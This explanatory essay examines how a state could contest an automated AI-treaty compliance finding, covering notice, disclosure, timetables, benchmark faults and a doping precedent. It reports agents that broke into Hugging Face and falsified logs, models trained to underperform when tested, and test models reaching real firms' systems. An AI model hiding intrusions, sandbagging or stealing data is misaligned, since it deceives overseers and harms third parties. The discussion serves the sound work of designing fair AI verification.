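# How a state accused by an automated AI compliance finding can contest it

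## What an automated compliance finding is, and what due process means for a state

An automated compliance finding is a statement that a state has broken an international agreement on AI, based mainly on tests that software agents ran and scored. Nobody has issued one yet. No treaty limits what an AI model may be able to do, and no international body inspects models. But governments have started to talk about limits, and AI systems already do much of the work of testing other AI systems, so a future treaty could set limits and use AI agents to check them. Its inspectorate (the international body that tests models and reports on compliance) would send agents to test a model, then tell a government that the result was over the limit. That government, the accused state, may think the result is wrong. Due process is the set of rules that give it a fair chance to answer the accusation, including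 what it should be able to see, ask for and say in reply.

Older inspectorates are only a partial guide to automated compliance findings. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares AI with past arms control treaties and finds that inspectors face a different question. At a chemical plant they check whether a substance is present, but with AI they must determine whether a capability is dangerous, which no instrument can measure directly. People and software reach that conclusion through a series of choices, and the accused state can dispute each of them.

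### From a treaty limit to a report

An invented case makes the steps easier to follow. A treaty forbids deploying a model that completes more than 20% of a secret set of 100 long tasks, each a job of many steps that would take a skilled person hours or days. A company in State A builds and releases a model. The inspectorate's agents test it and report that it completed 27 of the 100 tasks. State A denies the breach. To produce that report, people or software had to do the following.

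1. Set the limit. Negotiators begin with a harm they want to prevent, such as AI systems that carry out cyberattacks without human help, and agree on a line that nobody may cross.
2. Choose a test that stands for the limit. "Dangerous" is not a number, so experts write a test design: the tasks, the instructions, the tools the model may use, the computer environment it works in, the scoring rule and the limit of 20%. The tasks stay secret because a developer who had them could train a model to pass them, or to fail them.
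3. Run the tests. An evaluation agent, itself an AI system, prepares the environment, gives the tested model a task and lets it work until it finishes or runs out of time. Software keeps a transcript of every prompt, output, tool call and result.
4. Grade each run. The grader may be a short program that checks whether the right file exists at the end, or another AI model that reads the transcript and gives a verdict.
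5. Add up the grades. The scoring rule has to settle how many tries a task gets and what to do with runs that crash. This matters a good deal. A model with an even chance at a task passes it 50% of the time on one try, and 87.5% of the time if one success in three tries is enough.
6. Get a human signature. An inspector takes responsibility for the result, after reading all of the transcripts, a sample or none.
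7. Report. The inspectorate tells State A and the other parties that State A has broken the treaty.

If State A can show that the grader wrongly passed seven of the 27 tasks, the count falls to 20, the most the treaty allows. State A can also contest the finding without disputing the count. The agents measured what a model can do, but the treaty forbids deploying it, so the inspectorate must also establish that the tested model is the one the company released, with the same settings and safeguards, and that State A is responsible for the company under the treaty.

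Agents already run and grade tests, and sometimes design them. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released two open-source tools for this in late 2025. With Petri, a researcher describes a situation. An auditor agent then holds a long conversation with the tested model, playing the user and faking the results of any tools the model calls, and a judge model scores the transcript. With Bloom, the researcher only describes a behaviour, such as flattery, and agents invent the scenarios, run them, grade them and calculate how often the behaviour appeared. Both tools test for bad behaviour rather than for success at long tasks, and people still decide what to look for and what to do about the result. But given a line of treaty text, a similar system could report the percentage of tests in which a model broke it before any person had read a transcript.

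An inspector also cannot assume the transcript is accurate. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A model capable of that could also falsify the record of its own test.

### What exists in late 2026

Nothing like State A's inspectorate exists, though there are many proposals for international rules. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* lists those that governments brought to the UN General Assembly in September 2026. Türkiye wanted a UN convention, Singapore a framework convention, and Germany and Singapore mandatory testing and incident reporting. Finland and Norway led a declaration, backed by more than 30 countries, that urged states to explore whether the world needs a new AI institution. UN Secretary-General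 António Guterres has since asked member states to set up a framework for AI risks with independent oversight by 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December. It is still unsettled who would have the power to enforce any rules, as Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) points out.

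Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new body modelled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. It would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an on-site inspection. The trigger would be automatic because states tend not to demand inspections when the violator has a powerful patron. This is awkward for an accused state, which would have no accusing government to question, only the output of a monitoring system. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) covers an earlier stage, turning a policy goal into a specific claim that can be checked. In State A's treaty, that means going from "dangerous" to "more than 20 of 100".

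Opinions differ on whether any of this could work. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, judges that states could not verify rules on data centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) also takes the view that outsiders could verify and audit limits on frontier development. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) calls the demand for an agreement on AI and biological weapons disconnected from reality. Some plans would need no model tests. One, discussed in the Nautilus interview *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, would halt production, for perhaps ten years, of chips that can train new models, and inspectors would mostly look at hardware.

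The United States and China, home to the leading developers, have begun talks on AI. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, quotes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese version, in which Xi wanted AI to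 always remain under human control. None of this lets either country test the other's models, and the experts whom VOA interviewed expect warnings about incidents at most, not comprehensive governance. The exchange on testing may still be useful groundwork, because two governments that have never compared their test methods will struggle to agree on what a result of 27 out of 100 means.

The closest thing to an official plan for verification by AI concerns biology. On 23 September 2025, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would lead enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention, and promised "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The convention bans biological weapons but has no standing inspection system, and the last big attempt to add one failed in 2001, when the United States refused to support it. Trump's system would use AI to check what states do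 in biology, not test AI models, but a state that it flagged would have much the same trouble as State A.

Little has come of the pledge. In October the United States (2025) repeated it at the UN and invited others to join in building "trustworthy 21st century tools". By December, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) had noted the lack of further action and reported that no expert saw a way for AI alone to close the convention's verification gap. American officials held a side event in Geneva on 15 December. Its flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (United States, 2025), included "What exactly is AI?" in its list of questions.

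The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a writer with 29 years of experience of the convention's meetings, is scathing about the event. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno said only that AI could "possibly support eventual verification measures", and the speakers sidestepped questions about how to ensure that such a system worked. The United States submitted no working paper. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) is more positive and treats DiNanno's presence as a sign of political attention, but it also found many aspects unresolved. When the convention's working group met again in August 2026, the only working paper submitted by the opening was Iran's, on attacks on peaceful facilities. By then, the US delegation was raising questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the draft text on verification, according to CBW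 Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group has one more session, in December, before it reports to a review conference in 2027.

### What due process means for a state

Lawyers use "due process" for a set of guarantees that keep a decision-maker from condemning someone unheard, or on evidence that nobody could test. For a state facing a compliance finding they come to this:

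| Guarantee | What the accused state gets | What State A would ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The accusation, in time to answer it | Which model, which version, which test, on what dates |
| Disclosure | The evidence behind the accusation | The test design and the transcripts behind the 27 passes |
| A chance to answer | Room for its own evidence and arguments before the decision | A hearing for its engineers, and perhaps a repeat of the test |
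| An impartial decider | A judge with no stake in the result | Somebody other than the inspectors who ran the test |
| Reasons | An explanation that leads from the evidence to the result | Why each disputed pass counts as a pass |
| Review | A second look by another body | A body with the power to set the finding aside |

The surest source of such rights is the treaty itself. States accept obligations by consent, and when they negotiate an inspectorate they can also specify what it owes a state it accuses. If they forget to, or cannot agree, the accused state has to look for these rights elsewhere.

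State A might turn to general principles of law, which the Statute of the International Court of Justice requires the court to apply alongside treaties and custom. Two old principles fit its case: the other side must be heard, and nobody may judge their own cause. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the present court's forerunner, applied the second to governments in 1925, when it advised the Council of the League of Nations on a dispute between Britain and Turkey over the border of Iraq. The Council had to decide unanimously, and the court held that the two states' votes would not count towards unanimity. It is less certain that such principles bind an inspectorate. They developed for courts and councils that make decisions, and an inspectorate could reply that it only reports a measurement and leaves the decision to others. The parties to a treaty can also agree on different rules.

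Scholars of global administrative law have an answer to that reply. In *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005), Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart argue that many international bodies in effect act as administrators, much as national agencies do, and should meet comparable standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision and review. An inspectorate whose reports set off sanctions would be a clear example. But their argument is largely about how such bodies ought to behave, with only scattered support in practice. Carol Harlow, in *Global Administrative Law* (2006), doubted that anyone could identify a universal set of such principles, and suspected that a set built from Western administrative law would protect Western interests. A government that wants these rights would do better to get them written into the treaty before it signs.

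State A also differs from a criminal defendant. Human rights treaties guarantee a fair trial to individuals, not to governments, and a state cannot be imprisoned. State A also has advantages that few defendants have. Its company has the model, the logs and the engineers who understand them. It can refuse to let inspectors in or leave the treaty, and it may have a vote in the body that decides the case. Protections meant for a weak defendant facing a strong prosecutor, such as the right to stay silent, therefore suit it poorly. A small state is closer to the ordinary defendant. It may have to answer for a foreign company's model in a data centre on its soil, with no one in government able to read a transcript. The company may stand to lose the most money, but it can take part in a dispute between states only if the treaty allows it.

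### The case for such rights, and the objections

The most obvious reason to let the accused state answer is accuracy. State A knows the model better than the inspectorate does, and its engineers might see within an hour that the agents had tested a version the company never released, or that the test itself was faulty. An answer can also reveal bias in what the inspectorate chose to examine. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* warns that software of the kind Trump proposed would flag the most open states. Of the 113 states that filed voluntary declarations under the convention, 74 kept theirs restricted, so a system trained on public data would mostly scrutinise the minority that had published. An AI inspectorate could have the same bias, because a model that anyone can download is much easier to test than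 one that a ministry keeps to itself.

A finding also has to convince governments that are reluctant to accept it. A proposal in Georgetown Security Studies Review predicts that states will reject "black box" judgments, and argues that AI should support human analysts and never decide compliance itself. For any concern the software raises, it suggests notice, explicit reasons, time for a written reply and, if doubts remain, the consultations between states that the convention already provides for. These steps cover much of the table above, even though the proposal is only for a one-year voluntary trial on public data, where much less is at stake than in an accusation of breach.

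Arms control history gives some support to the point about acceptance. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find institutional inspectors, as opposed to inspectors from a rival state, in 47.4% of multilateral arrangements and 4.9% of bilateral ones, and argue that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as political. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same database and finds that institutional bodies handle 9 of the 13 challenge verifications, the kind that follow an accusation, although they account for only 21% of all the arrangements. Thirteen is a small number, and the figures cover only who does the inspecting, not whether accused states accepted the findings.

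A domestic case better illustrates what happens when the procedure is missing. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after concern about a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Biometric Update notes that this raised questions about the evidence behind the restriction and how anyone could review it. Anthropic still complied with its own government, but a foreign state that received such an order with as little explanation could refuse.

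The objections to all this are serious. The most obvious is delay, because notice, replies and repeat tests take time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say AI capabilities change on a cycle of 6 to 24 months, so the company could easily replace the model before a year-long dispute ended. If the model is dangerous, it may harm people in the meantime, which is a reason to allow some action before the dispute is over.

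Secrets are at risk on both sides. If State A sees the 100 tasks, its companies can train on them and the inspectorate has to write new ones. If the inspectorate defends its finding in front of all the parties, it may reveal how State A's model works. An essay in War on the Rocks on monitoring training compute describes this as a general problem in verifying AI limits, since each extra measure of assurance may expose valuable information and protecting that information leaves doubt. Governments must also consider what a rival with better AI could later infer from the data it has stored. The essay proposes letting the inspected state check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on, but concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile government. Harack and colleagues regard the same tension between showing compliance and staying secure as the central political challenge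 for some of the agreements they examine.

These rights also help states that cheat. A dishonest state can learn how to pass from the same documents an honest state needs to find a mistake. Once State A's company knows the grader's criteria for success, it can train its next model to stop just short of meeting them whenever the model is being tested. A guilty state can also stall by demanding every transcript and contesting all 27 passes one by one.

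These burdens vary between the rights in the table. Telling State A what it is accused of takes a day and reveals almost nothing, and an impartial decider costs money but exposes few secrets. Most of the difficulty comes from full disclosure of the tasks and from repeated testing. It therefore seems reasonable for a treaty to promise notice, a reply, an impartial decider and reasons in every case, and for states to bargain hardest over how much of the evidence the accused state sees, and when.

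Technical experts cannot settle that bargain for the negotiators. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to police a nuclear test ban, and the United States was asking for seven. According to War on the Rocks, each number was a government's judgment of how much doubt it could accept, not a seismologist's. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors. The governments behind State A's treaty would have to make two such judgments, one about the 20% line and one about how sure of the 27 they must be before they call it a breach.

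## Telling the state what it is accused of, and setting the timetable

Once the inspectorate is confident enough in the 27 passes to call them a breach, it must notify State A. The notice sets out what the government must answer and starts the response period. If the notice is vague, State A's engineers will spend the first days of that period working out which model the inspectorate means.

### What the notice should contain

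The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a useful minimum for what an accusation should contain. A government that suspects another of a breach can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at very short notice. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies explains that inspectors can go to any facility in the suspected state, declared or not. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors. Its official text of the treaty, *Chemical Weapons Convention*, requires the requesting government to name the state and the size and type of the site, cite the provisions at issue, describe the possible breach and its circumstances, and supply all appropriate information behind its concern.

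That is enough for a suspicion that inspectors are about to check. With an automated finding the checking has already happened, so State A also needs to know how it went: which version the agents tested, when and where, how uncertain the result is, and how much of the work people did. It also needs to know what evidence it can see and when it must reply. An invented notice might read:

> **To the Government of State A, 2 June**
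>
> The inspectorate intends to report that State A has broken Article 4 of the treaty, which forbids the deployment of any model that completes more than 20% of the reserved tasks and makes each state answerable for companies based on its territory. The finding concerns Model M, build 3.2, which a company based in State A released on 4 May. We tested it from our laboratory in Geneva between 11 and 15 May, through the company's public service and with its usual safeguards on. Model M completed 27 of 100 tasks, with one try at each. The 95% range is 19% to 36%, which allows for chance but not for grading mistakes. An evaluation agent ran the tests and a grader model scored them. One inspector read the transcripts of the 27 passes, but nobody has read the other 73. From 3 June your experts can read all 100 transcripts, the grader's verdicts and the scoring rule at our office. They may not take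 copies, because we still use the tasks. Please acknowledge this notice within 36 hours, and tell us by 7 June whether we have the right model, build and dates. Your full answer is due 30 days after your experts get access to the evidence. Please keep build 3.2 and its logs unchanged until the case ends.

The range matters because it includes the 20% limit. A model exactly at the limit, with a one-in-five chance of passing every task, would still pass 27 or more about 6% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and luck matters less if a model nearly always passes the easy ones and fails the hard ones. State A should hear about this doubt on the first day, not after a month of work. The sentence about who read what is just as useful, because it shows how little human checking the count received.

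The inspectorate tells State A that it "intends to report" the breach so that State A can answer before other governments hear of it. A correction issued after they hear may never fully undo the effect of the accusation.

### The chemical weapons timetable

Governments that belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention should, whenever possible, first try to clear up doubts by asking each other. According to *Article IX* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a government that receives such a question must answer within 10 days, with enough information to settle the doubt and an explanation of how the information does so.

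A government can also send its question through the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states that oversees compliance. The Council forwards the question within 24 hours, the accused state again has 10 days to answer, and the Council passes the answer back within another 24 hours. If the asking government finds the answer inadequate, it can ask for more, and the Council can have experts examine the available data. If 60 days pass without a resolution, or the matter is urgent, the asking government can request a special session of all the member states.

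It can also skip these steps and request a challenge inspection, which starts much faster. The OPCW must notify the accused state at least 12 hours before the inspection team arrives at the point of entry. The state then has up to 108 hours from the team's arrival to let it into the site, which is 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the edge of the site plus 72 hours to agree where the edge is. At sites the state has already declared, the team should reach the edge within 24 hours and usually get in after a briefing of at most three hours.

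The two sides also use this time to negotiate managed access. The state may cover equipment or remove papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the concern in another way. Meanwhile, inspectors can film the exits and check vehicles leaving the site.

Inspectors can spend at most 84 hours on site unless the accused state agrees to more. They submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of their return, and the accuser, the accused state and the Council promptly receive it. The accused state gets a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection. It can identify confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons that it wants kept inside OPCW, and it can propose changes. OPCW's staff must consider the proposed changes and adopt them "wherever possible", but at their own discretion.

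The final report is due within 30 days of the end of the inspection. If the draft arrives on the last permitted day, only 10 days remain for comments and revisions. If everyone uses the full time allowed, the final report comes about 38 days after the team arrives. The accused state can also submit its own assessment, which the OPCW circulates to every member state, and can take part in the Council's review.

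Nobody knows whether these deadlines would hold. As of July 2025, no government had requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Governments have instead asked for ad hoc missions in places including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have used the procedure in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes. Britain more recently accused Russia of using riot control agents in Ukraine and asked OPCW to identify those responsible, in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. In the same statement, it asked Sudan to investigate separate allegations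 itself.

The lack of requests could mean that the threat of an inspection deters cheating, or that governments find the procedure too confrontational to use. Either way, there is no evidence that a reluctant state would open a site within 108 hours, or that 84 hours would be long enough to find anything.

By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not designated a point of entry and 20 had not given usable information on visas. OPCW warns that such gaps could seriously affect its ability to respond promptly. It trains for challenge inspections, and 13 people practised complex scenarios with live chemical agents in Slovakia that May. However, an exercise cannot show how a hostile government would behave.

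Negotiators of an AI treaty can therefore copy the order of the steps more confidently than the number of hours allowed for each. They could also rehearse more cheaply than chemical inspectors can. A volunteer government could contest a deliberately flawed finding about an old model, and someone could time each stage.

### A faster draft for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) borrows from the chemical convention but shortens its deadlines. It is a draft treaty that mainly limits the computing power anyone may use to train a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants governments to halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans.

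Under Article XI of the draft, a government with a concern notifies the accused state, the Director-General and an Executive Council, to be led by the United States and China. The accused state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify the matter within 5 days. If this doesn't resolve the concern, the accuser can ask the Council to help. The Council can have its technical staff compile documents or hold closed sessions, and the accuser can request a challenge inspection.

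An inspection under Article X requires credible information about dangerous AI activities. The accused state must open the suspected site within 24 hours of the Council's call. During those hours, officials from another member state can search people and vehicles leaving the site. Both the accuser and the accused state must approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

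| Step | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge a concern | No deadline | 36 hours |
| Answer it | 10 days | 5 days |
| Open the site | 108 hours after the team arrives in the country | 24 hours after the Council's call |
| Finish on site | 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more | No deadline |
| Show the state a draft report | 20 days after the inspection | No such step |
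| Issue the final report | 30 days after the inspection | No deadline |

Scher and colleagues halved the 10-day period because digital developments can spread so quickly, and they think even 5 days may be too long. They also hope a fast procedure will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting on their own, for instance by sabotaging a data centre. But they set deadlines only for the accused state, not for the ruling. If State A replied on the fifth day, it and any nervous neighbour could still wait months for a ruling. The draft also does not specify what the first notification must contain.

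Five days is reasonable for the kind of accusation this draft mostly covers. A government can usually find out in that time whether a warehouse contains undeclared AI chips. A dispute over a test score would be harder to resolve in five days, but the draft does not base accusations on test scores. Inspectors may test models under the draft, but they use the results to decide whether the limits need to change.

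### What State A can do in the time

State A can easily acknowledge a notice within 36 hours, and five days is enough time to ask its company which build was online between 11 and 15 May and with which safeguards. If the finding identified the wrong model, the dispute could therefore end in its first week.

Reading the transcripts takes longer. If an expert needs three hours to follow a long task properly, the 27 passes would take 81 hours, or three and a half working days for three experts. All 100 transcripts would take 300 hours, or 12 and a half working days for the same three. Ten experts could finish in four days, leaving State A one day to write its answer. A small state that first had to find and hire its experts would miss both the five-day and the ten-day deadlines. AI tools could speed up the reading, but somebody would have to check their work, and State A's complaint may be about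 a lack of human checking.

A rerun is unlikely to fit either deadline. If each run can last a day and the inspectorate has the computers for 20 at a time, one round of 100 runs takes five days. Before it starts, the two sides have to agree who will run the test, on which copy of the model and with what settings. Afterwards, somebody has to grade and read the transcripts. A month seems realistic if both sides cooperate. The chemical convention allows about that long between the end of an inspection and the final report.

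### When the clock should start

A short fixed deadline limits how long a guilty state can stall, which matters a lot if the model is dangerous. But an inspectorate can use up a short deadline by sending its documents late. If the transcripts arrive on the fourth day of five, State A will probably deny everything, and nobody will learn much from its answer.

A long deadline, such as 90 days, allows time to consult experts and rerun the analysis. But it keeps an honest government under suspicion for three months, which is a long time when AI models change so quickly.

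The treaty could instead start the clock only when State A has received all the evidence, which would give the inspectorate a good reason to hand it over quickly. But some tasks will stay secret, and part of the case may rest on foreign intelligence that no government will release. State A could therefore delay the start indefinitely by insisting that something was missing.

The specimen notice uses a mixture of these. State A has five days for questions it can answer from its company's records, and 30 days for everything else, counted from when its experts can see the evidence listed in the notice. A dispute over a missing document should go to somebody outside the team that ran the test, who could add days without stopping the clock. There should also be a final cut-off, perhaps 60 days after the notice, the point at which the chemical convention lets a dissatisfied government turn to the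 full membership. The inspectorate should lose the right to rely on any listed document it has not produced by then. All of these numbers are guesses, and a rehearsal might show that some are badly wrong.

### Surprise tests and surprise accusations

The inspectorate should not announce its tests of a public service in advance, because a company that knew when the agents were coming could put a weaker model online for the week. Once the inspectorate has saved the transcripts, this reason for secrecy no longer applies, because State A cannot change what the model did in May.

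The chemical convention also allows inspections at short notice but requires that the accused state be told the accusation first. A state gets 12 hours' notice of a challenge inspection, compared with at least 120 hours for a routine inspection of an ordinary chemical plant. The accuser can withhold the exact location until the 12-hour deadline. But the OPCW must send the accused state the full request, including the suspected breach and the provisions at issue, before the inspectors arrive.

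State A or its company could still destroy evidence after the notice arrives. The company holds the logs that show which build the public was using, and an engineer can delete a model in minutes. Guards who search vehicles at the gate, as under the chemical convention and the draft AI treaty, would not notice the deletion. Where it can, the inspectorate should secure a frozen copy (an unaltered copy of the model and its settings) before it sends the notice. That is simple for a model that anyone can download. For a model that runs only on the company's own servers, the treaty would have to require companies to keep every released build and its logs for at least a year or so. With that duty, the inspectorate would have little reason to delay telling State A what it had found.

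## Opening the test design

By 7 June, State A's company has checked its records and agrees that the agents tested build 3.2 on the dates in the notice. The dispute now moves to the 100 tasks. A model can pass a badly made task without having the ability the task was meant to measure. Nobody can spot this from the number 27, so State A's experts have to see how the test works.

### What State A needs to see

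A complete test design would include:

- the tasks, where they came from and who has already seen them, because a model may have met a published task in training
- the instructions to the evaluation agent and the tested model, because a careless agent can give hints
- the tools and the number of attempts that the model gets
- the test environment, with its files and network connections, because somebody may have left the answer in it
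- the grader, with examples of answers that it should accept and reject
- the grounds for the limit: why 20% and not 30%, and which models and tasks the experts used when they chose it

An inspectorate could publish most of this without revealing any of the tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, already does so for FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* prints the standard instructions in full. The model can write and run Python code, for up to 30 seconds per run. It can use a million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) and has to submit an answer once it reaches 660,000. A correct answer scores one point and anything else scores nothing. The page also gives the version numbers of the mathematical software, while all but 12 of the 338 problems stay private. With that much information, State A's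 engineers could rebuild the set-up, run their own tasks in it and see whether Model M behaved oddly.

They still couldn't tell whether the secret tasks were any good.

### What auditors found inside three tests

Between February and July 2026, auditors found serious faults in three well-known tests of AI models. In each case they had access to the tasks and the graders.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from open-source software. A model reads the bug report and writes a fix, and test programs that it cannot see check whether the fix works. Three experts reviewed each problem before the set came out in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), a closer look at 138 of the problems found material faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the bug report had not asked for. One test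 accepted only fixes with a function called "get_annotation", which the report never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work that the report had not mentioned. Both faults make scores too low, because working fixes fail.

The company also found a fault that makes scores too high. The bugs and their fixes are on the public internet, and every model it probed, including ones from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of at least some of them. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the model's reasoning used a detail from the software's release notes that was missing from the task.

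OpenAI advised developers to switch to another set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the advice five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Many have the same overly strict tests, or instructions that mislead the model or omit a requirement, which lowers scores. Others have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix can pass, which raises scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' history of changes, which also raises scores.

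Epoch AI wrote FrontierMath from scratch and kept it secret, but it had errors too. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known errors in 2% of problems and used 10% as a conservative figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reported that scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The errors had therefore mostly made models look weaker than they were.

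| Fault | Where auditors found it | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Grader demands details or work that the task did not ask for | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro | Too low |
| Instructions mislead the model | SWE-bench Pro | Too low |
| Errors in the problems or their answers | FrontierMath | Too low overall |
| Grader accepts incomplete work | SWE-bench Pro | Too high |
| Model saw the task or its solution in training | SWE-bench Verified | Too high |
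| Test environment contains the solution | SWE-bench Pro | Too high |

State A needs to find faults that made its score too high, and the audits probably undercount those because AI developers mostly want to know why their models fail. OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 tries. This is a poor way to find tasks that accept bad work, since models tend to pass them. Automated checks may also miss these tasks. In SWE-bench Pro, human engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's review with AI agents. State A should therefore have people examine the 27 passes, even if software has already cleared them.

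If the treaty had set a minimum instead, such as refusing 95% of requests for help with weapons, State A would look for graders that were too strict.

### Ten bad tasks

Suppose State A's experts find ten tasks whose graders accept wrong answers, and Model M was marked successful on all ten. Nobody knows whether it could have solved them correctly, so the inspectorate drops them. That leaves 17 successes in 90 tasks, or 18.9%, which is under the limit. Repeating the test would not have revealed the mistake, because the same graders would have accepted the same wrong answers.

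The result depends on how the inspectorate treats broken tasks. If it re-marks bad passes as failures, seven are enough for State A. If it drops them, State A needs nine, because the total shrinks too. Dropping eight leaves 19 of 92, or 20.7%, and dropping nine leaves 18 of 91, or 19.8%. The test design should specify the rule before anyone runs a test, or each side will argue for the one that suits it.

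State A also takes a risk by asking for an audit. The inspectorate can check the 73 failures for graders that rejected good work, which was the more common problem in the 2026 audits. If it found six such tasks and dropped them as well, the result would be 17 of 84, or 20.2%, and State A would be over the limit again. A fair review has to cover all 100 tasks, though State A would prefer to review only the 27 passes.

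### When a test reaches real systems

A test of hacking ability should run in a closed environment with imitation targets. In several cases in 2026, testers set up the environment wrongly, and the models reached real organisations' systems.

Suppose that in one of the 27 passes, the task was to steal a file from a simulated company, but somebody had left an internet connection open and Model M took a similar file from a real firm. The grader checked only that a file had arrived, so it recorded a success. The inspectorate should drop that run from the count, because the real firm may have been easier to break into than the simulated one. It should still report what happened, since a model that can break into a real company is worrying whatever its score. State A can't raise this unless it sees the network settings and the record of connections.

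It seems right for the inspectorate to pay for the damage to the firm, because the inspectorate gave Model M the task and built the environment. If the company in State A had hosted the test and configured the network, it should bear some or all of the cost.

The injured firm might have trouble collecting compensation. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* to the Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the same immunity from courts as diplomats, unless the head of the OPCW waives it. An AI treaty that copied this clause could leave the firm with nobody to sue, so the treaty would also need a rule on compensation.

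### A doping test without a proven limit

A test can be sound even if the limit for a positive result is not. That was the outcome when Andrus Veerpalu, an Estonian cross-country skier, appealed the three-year ban the International Ski Federation gave him after he tested positive for human growth hormone in 2011.

The body makes several forms of the hormone in fairly steady proportions. Injected hormone contains only one form, so it changes the ratio between them. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) set a "decision limit" for that ratio, above which a laboratory reports doping. It claimed that no more than one clean athlete in 10,000 would exceed the limit. Laboratories measured the ratio with two kits, whose limits for men were 1.81 and 1.68. Veerpalu's two samples gave 2.62 and 2.73 with the first kit and 3.07 and 2.00 with the second.

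In *CAS 2011/A/2566 Andrus Veerpalu v. International Ski Federation*, the Court of Arbitration for Sport accepted the test itself but, for three reasons, did not accept the proof behind its decision limits.

1. WADA had left some samples out of its studies, and the judges could not tell which ones or whether it had been right to do so.
2. It had calculated the original limits from very few people, 45 men for one kit and 48 for the other. That is a thin basis for estimating what happens once in 10,000 cases.
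3. Its account of the calculation changed. WADA's experts first described one type of statistical curve, then the federation said late in the case that two later studies, meant to confirm the limits, had used another.

In *Statisticians Introduce Science to International Doping Agency*, Fischer and Berry write that the change of curve became known only after Veerpalu's experts had received the data and Fischer had shown that the first curve did not fit. Both worked for Veerpalu's side, so their account is not neutral. But the judges also complained that only WADA and the federation knew exactly how WADA had calculated the limits.

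They refused to consider Veerpalu's earlier test results for a similar reason. The federation called the results suspiciously high but had not given him the records behind them. If the inspectorate wants to cite its tests of older versions of Model M, it should expect to open those too.

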